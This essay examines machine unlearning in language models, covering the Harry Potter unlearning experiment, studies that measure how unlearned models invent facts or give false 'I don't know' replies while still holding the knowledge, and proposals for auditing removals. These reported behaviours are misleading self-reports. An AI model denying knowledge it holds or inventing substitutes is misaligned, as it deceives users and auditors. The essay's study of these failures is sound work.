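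"I don't know" is true if the developer retrained the model without the story. If the developer only trained the model to refuse, it is false, because the right prompt can still get the model to reveal the repossession. Even when the answer is true, it can mislead, because the voter will probably assume that the model never happened to come across the story, when the developer deliberately removed it. "There is no record of that" would be false, since the newspaper's archive still has the story.

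A model that answers "I can't discuss that" withholds information without deceiving anyone, provided the developer doesn't attach a made-up reason, such as a nonexistent safety rule. The fourth answer is false, and a developer that trained the model to give it has lied to the voter. If the answer is a side effect of the unlearning method, the developer has made a mistake, which becomes harder to excuse once the developer knows how often it happens.

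The most candid answer a chatbot can give is "My developer removed information about this," but it is also the hardest to produce reliably. When a model is retrained without a story, nothing in its weights shows that the story was left out. The chatbot has to get that information from somewhere else, such as a list it checks, and that list would be another document connecting the minister, or the cobbler, with something they wanted forgotten.

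### The British actor Harry Potter

One of the first methods for making a language model forget part of its training data was designed to produce the fourth kind of answer. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model.

In "Who's Harry Potter?", Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich rejected plain gradient ascent because it damages ordinary language along with the knowledge it is meant to remove. They also saw that a model trained not to name Ron as Harry's best friend would name Hermione instead. So for each word in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model that had never read them would have predicted, and trained Llama 2 towards that prediction.

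They estimated these generic predictions in two ways. The first began with a copy of the model, which they trained further on the books until it would continue almost any suitable sentence with Harry Potter material. They then compared the scores that the two models gave to each possible next word:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Here v_baseline is the list of scores from the original model, v_reinforced is the list from the copy, and α is a positive number. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The formula therefore lowers the scores of only those words that scored higher after the extra training, which are the words tied to the books. The word that then scores highest is the generic prediction.

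For the second method, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Ron became "Tom". They put the substitutes into the text, recorded how the model continued it, and trained the model to continue the original text the same way.

The unlearning took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for the original training. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Scores on seven standard tests dropped by less than 2.5 percentage points. But when asked who Harry Potter was, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It described his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon.

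Eldan and Russinovich wanted a language model to answer as if it had never learned about Harry Potter. Models that lack a fact often make one up, so their measure rated an answer that invented an actor named Harry Potter as highly as an admission that the model didn't know. This does little harm in Harry Potter's case, because anyone can look him up.

*The Boy Who Survived*, a short reply from 2024, found that the altered model still mentioned Harry Potter repeatedly in a test of fewer than a dozen trials, and once credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Its acknowledgements include an apology to Jasper Fforde, a real fantasy writer whom its author had taken for a hallucination. People who know that a model makes things up start to doubt its true answers too.

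### How often the answers are invented

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods on the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. They call unlearning honest if the model stays accurate and honest about what it should still know, admits that it lacks the forgotten knowledge, and sticks to that admission when asked again. None of the methods met this standard.

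One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of the danger to patients' hearts. After unlearning with RMU, the successor to the CUT method, the model gave a made-up description of the drug. After a method based on gradient ascent, it produced strings of repeated symbols. A patient might believe the description, but nobody would be fooled by the useless symbols. It is odd that Gu and colleagues treat Vioxx as something a model ought to forget, because people have good reason to know that it was dangerous.

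The researchers then asked the WMDP questions as open-ended questions and counted how often each model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Whenever a model declined, they asked again.

| Model | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| After RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| After RMU and "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| After RMU and ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
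| After BLUR (a method similar to RMU) and ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU removed most of the model's ability to pick the right answer, but the model still answered almost every question without acknowledging the loss.

Training a model on "I don't know" replies produced many more refusals, but the model dropped most of them when asked again. A model given this training without first having the information removed said it didn't know, yet still chose correct answers when the same questions were multiple choice. This is the false "I don't know", and anyone who counted only refusals would have scored it as a success.

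Multiple-choice tests can mislead in the other direction. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the models altered by gradient ascent chose it very often. The models did the same when the researchers replaced that text with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the models picked each version about one time in five, as they would by chance, so they had been favoring the last option on the list. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), due to appear at a conference in February, compares twelve methods and likewise concludes that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked.

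ReVa, in the last two rows of the table, is Gu and colleagues' own remedy. They collected 20 prompts that the unlearned model had declined to answer and extracted from its activations a direction, r, that goes with declining. Further training on passages from the forget set then made this quantity small:

‖A(x) − c · r‖²

A(x) stands for the model's activations on a passage x, and c sets how far to push them. The training took about six minutes on two processors, compared with three and a half hours for the "I don't know" method, so time is a poor excuse for leaving a model to make things up. But after RMU and ReVa, the model still gave in or answered straight away on more than half the questions, and it rarely chose "I don't know" in multiple-choice tests. The tests covered only one subject.

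When a model has been trained to answer "I don't know" about certain subjects, the reply comes from that training, not from the model inspecting its own weights. A developer could train a model that still holds the facts to give the same reply. The reply is therefore good evidence of removal only when the developer also shows, by other tests, that the knowledge is gone.

The paper *Replay What Matters* measured the same problem with famous people as the targets, scoring the truthfulness of a model's replies about them. The original model scored 91.5. Gradient ascent alone lowered the score to 43.2, and a gentler related method lowered it to 36.3. Two methods that reward the model for refusing scored 95.7 and 94.7, but the second also cut the model's score on related subjects from 87.6 to 74.1.

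Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tried to make a language model forget a fact by omitting it instead of replacing it. When a model predicts the next word, it gives some words in the passage more weight than others, a mechanism known as *attention*. Their method trains the model to shift weight from the words that carry the fact, such as "father" and "hairdresser" in a sentence about somebody's family, to neutral words. They contrast this with methods that push the model towards an alternative. Steering it away from "Einstein was a physicist" may yield "scientist", which reveals part of the fact, or "dancer", which is false.

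Tan and colleagues' results conflict with the strict test of unlearning, in which the altered model should behave like one retrained without the forget set. They made a model forget five fictitious authors whose details it had learned from a benchmark. Their method produced a model less like a retrained one than did two rival methods that favour substitute words. They reply that the test is a poor guide here, because a refusal, a minimal answer or even silence would be better than a made-up answer. This is a reasonable reply, since a model that had never encountered these authors would probably invent lives for them, and a perfect imitation of that model would do the same.

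Yoon and colleagues, who defend the strict test, can keep it as a measure of whether the data still influences the model, but it doesn't settle what the model should say. A developer could remove the data as thoroughly as possible and then train the model to admit ignorance, even though that training makes it less like a model retrained without the data.

### Putting a falsehood in a fact's place

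Replacing the minister's repossession with a false story is worse than removing it, because a voter who has been given an answer stops looking. Replacement can also harm people who had nothing to do with the request. Suppose Daniel asked the developer to make its model forget the robbery, and the developer applied the substitution method to the newspaper report. "Daniel" might become "Tom", as "Ron" did in the Harry Potter experiment. The developer would then be training its model to say that a man called Tom robbed the shop and blinded Ruth. Anyone called Tom with a similar trade could end up in the same position as Dorian or Holmen.

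A person who asks to be forgotten has no right to a false story. Basu's argument gives the cobbler a reason to want others to let go of her debt, but not a right to have them believe she never owed anything. They can leave her alone without believing that.

A defender of substitution could point out that it hides the removal better than a refusal does. A nosy neighbour who gets a refusal learns that there is something to find, while one who is told "he has always been an electrician" is satisfied. States accept this reasoning when they give a protected witness a false name and false papers. But someone may be killed without that protection, an official body decides each case, and the witness must still give true evidence. Few people who want an old debt forgotten could make a comparable argument. If someone's life is in danger, the model could protect them nearly as well by refusing such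 questions about everyone.

Developers who never meant to deceive have a better defence, since the talking cat was a by-product of imitating ignorance. That excuse was reasonable in 2023, but not for a developer that now uses such a method on facts about real people or medicines and chooses not to test what the model says instead.

### A notice that gives the secret away

Telling users that information has been removed can defeat the purpose of removing it. In 2023 Floridi imagined someone asking ChatGPT about Mario Costeja González's bankruptcy. He wrote that it might withhold the answer and cite a decision of the EU's highest court as the reason. That explanation would be honest, but it would also confirm that Costeja had gone to court over his financial past. Similarly, a customer who learned that the cobbler had got something removed might imagine something worse than an old repossession.

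Google ran into this problem in June 2014, when it began to delist pages. It had wanted to show a notice on results from which it had removed something, as it does with other legal removals, but regulators did not want searchers to be able to tell when a page had been delisted. Google settled on a vague notice that some results "may have been removed" under European data protection law, which it says it shows for most names, whether or not it has delisted anything. Search Engine Roundtable (2014) reported the puzzlement of a Dutch user whose friends' names triggered the notice even though they had never made a request. The trade site Search Engine Land pointed out that readers could no longer tell from the notice which results had been censored.

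Governments have used the same device for longer. In 1975 a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop newspapers writing about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. An agency that uses this reply must also use it when it has no records, because otherwise people could infer from the reply that records exist.

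Language models currently fail this condition. The original model in Gu and colleagues' tests declined fewer than 2% of the biology questions. If a model makes up a career for any stranger but says "I don't know" about Dorian, that answer singles him out. The developer can fix this by training the model to admit ignorance about everyone it lacks reliable information on. Ordinary users would then find it hard to spot Dorian's removal, and the model would be less likely to tell Holmen falsely that he had murdered his children. Specialists with a classifier might still detect that the model had unlearned something.

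Telling the publisher instead of the reader creates a different problem. When the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) fined Google, it explained that Google's notices to site owners revealed who had made a request, and that an owner could move the page to a new address, where Google would list it again. According to IAPP's *Swedish DPA fines Google in RTBF case*, the order lets Google notify owners only if the requester agrees.

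ARTICLE 19 called the order worrying for freedom of expression. Fortune reported that Google argued its notices were useful because they let it correct mistakes. A rule that requires the requester's consent loses most of this benefit, because the people with the weakest cases have the least reason to agree. A model has no link to restore, but a newspaper that found out a model had been made to forget a report could reprint it, and the next model might learn it from there.

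Harvard's Lumen database goes furthest towards openness. It began in 2002 as Chilling Effects and collects the demands that companies receive to take material off the internet, most of which concern copyright. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher there, identified about 34,000 notices that seemed to belong to an organised abuse of copyright law. Someone would copy a critical article onto a new website, backdate the copy, and then report the original as plagiarism. Each notice looked ordinary by itself, and the pattern became visible only because the notices were collected in one place.

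The same openness hurts people like the cobbler, because a collection of erasure requests shows what people want forgotten. Spain's regulator fined Google that year, partly for sending such requests to Lumen. It objected that someone who asks for data to disappear should not find the request in another database.

A model need not announce each removal, and it shouldn't when the information concerns a private person. But it must not deny that information was removed, and its developer should say openly that it removes some personal information on request, so that a model's ignorance about someone proves nothing. The notice can be more specific when the removal doesn't concern a private person. A developer that filters out virology, or makes a model avoid the Tiananmen protests, can say so next to the answer without exposing anyone's secrets. The general notice is less satisfactory because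 it covers politicians as well as private people, and a reader cannot tell which of them a removal protects.

### Openness without exposure

Several proposals would let people check removals without revealing each one to the public. The simplest is for developers to state which of the three modes of forgetting they used: never knowing, imperfect forgetting or suppression. This would stop a company from calling a filter "erasure", and would let Dorian judge how much protection he has. But developers would not have to state what they removed or why, so a removal made at a minister's request and honestly labelled "retrained" would look entirely proper.

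To document its reasons for each removal, a developer could log the date, the kind of person who asked, the grounds, the method, the test results and the employee who decided. It could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of each entry, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. Each entry would need to include a random number, or outsiders could guess names until the codes matched. If an official later rewrote the log, the hashes would no longer match. But employees could still leave out a request made by phone, and exclusion before training usually involves no request to record. The log would also be highly sensitive, because it would have to keep the accusation against Dorian to show that the model had forgotten it.

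Totals and categories expose much less, and Google's experience shows that they can still be informative. *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study by Google staff, covers requests to delist 3.2 million web addresses. Just 1,000 requesters accounted for 16% of the requests. *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* puts the total number of requesters at about 502,000, so those 1,000 were roughly 0.2% of them. The study also found that 17% of removals concerned the requester's legal history, including crimes. Similar figures for a model would show whether a few reputation firms or government offices were behind many of its gaps. They would also reveal the pattern in the two hundred landlords' requests about old wiring fines, which look harmless one at a time.

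Totals hide the single removal that matters, because one finance minister is counted with thousands of cobblers. If the developer published a separate count for ministers, a "1" in a small country would identify him. The developer also chooses the categories. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* says that the company publishes anonymised examples but cannot share more about individual cases or the decision process, because it has to protect the people who asked.

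An independent inspector with access the public lacks could draw a random sample of removals, read the requests, and put the same questions to the model before and after. This would catch bad decisions in the sample, and developers that had only hidden what they claimed to have removed. Researchers have begun to build the tools, and *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) proposes a framework for auditing unlearning in language models. But Aslam and colleagues note that current tests mostly try known ways of extracting information, which offers little assurance against methods invented later. An inspector who relied on multiple-choice scores, or asked each question only once, would also have been misled by several of the models that Gu and colleagues tested.

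Much depends on who appoints the inspector. China's internet regulator also audits chatbots, but to make sure that the censorship works. An inspector who answered to the finance minister's government would be little use to the voter. A panel drawn from the press, the courts and data protection bodies would be harder to capture, and it should be free to publish its findings about the developer, but not the names.

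Appeals would deal with individual cases. Under Google's procedure, a person whose request fails gets a brief explanation by email and can appeal, and developers could easily copy this for erasure requests. Appeals against removals that the developer has granted are harder to arrange, because the people who lose by a removal don't know it happened. British courts have faced a related problem in national security cases, where a person may not be allowed to see the secret evidence against them. The courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue on the person's behalf without telling them what it is.

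A public advocate of this kind could read requests that involve officials, serious crimes or a named victim, and argue for keeping the information before the developer removed it. The advocate could argue for keeping the minister's story and ask Ruth what she would lose. No advocate could read every request at Google's scale, so requests from obscure people would normally go through unopposed, even if one came from a young lawyer who later became finance minister.
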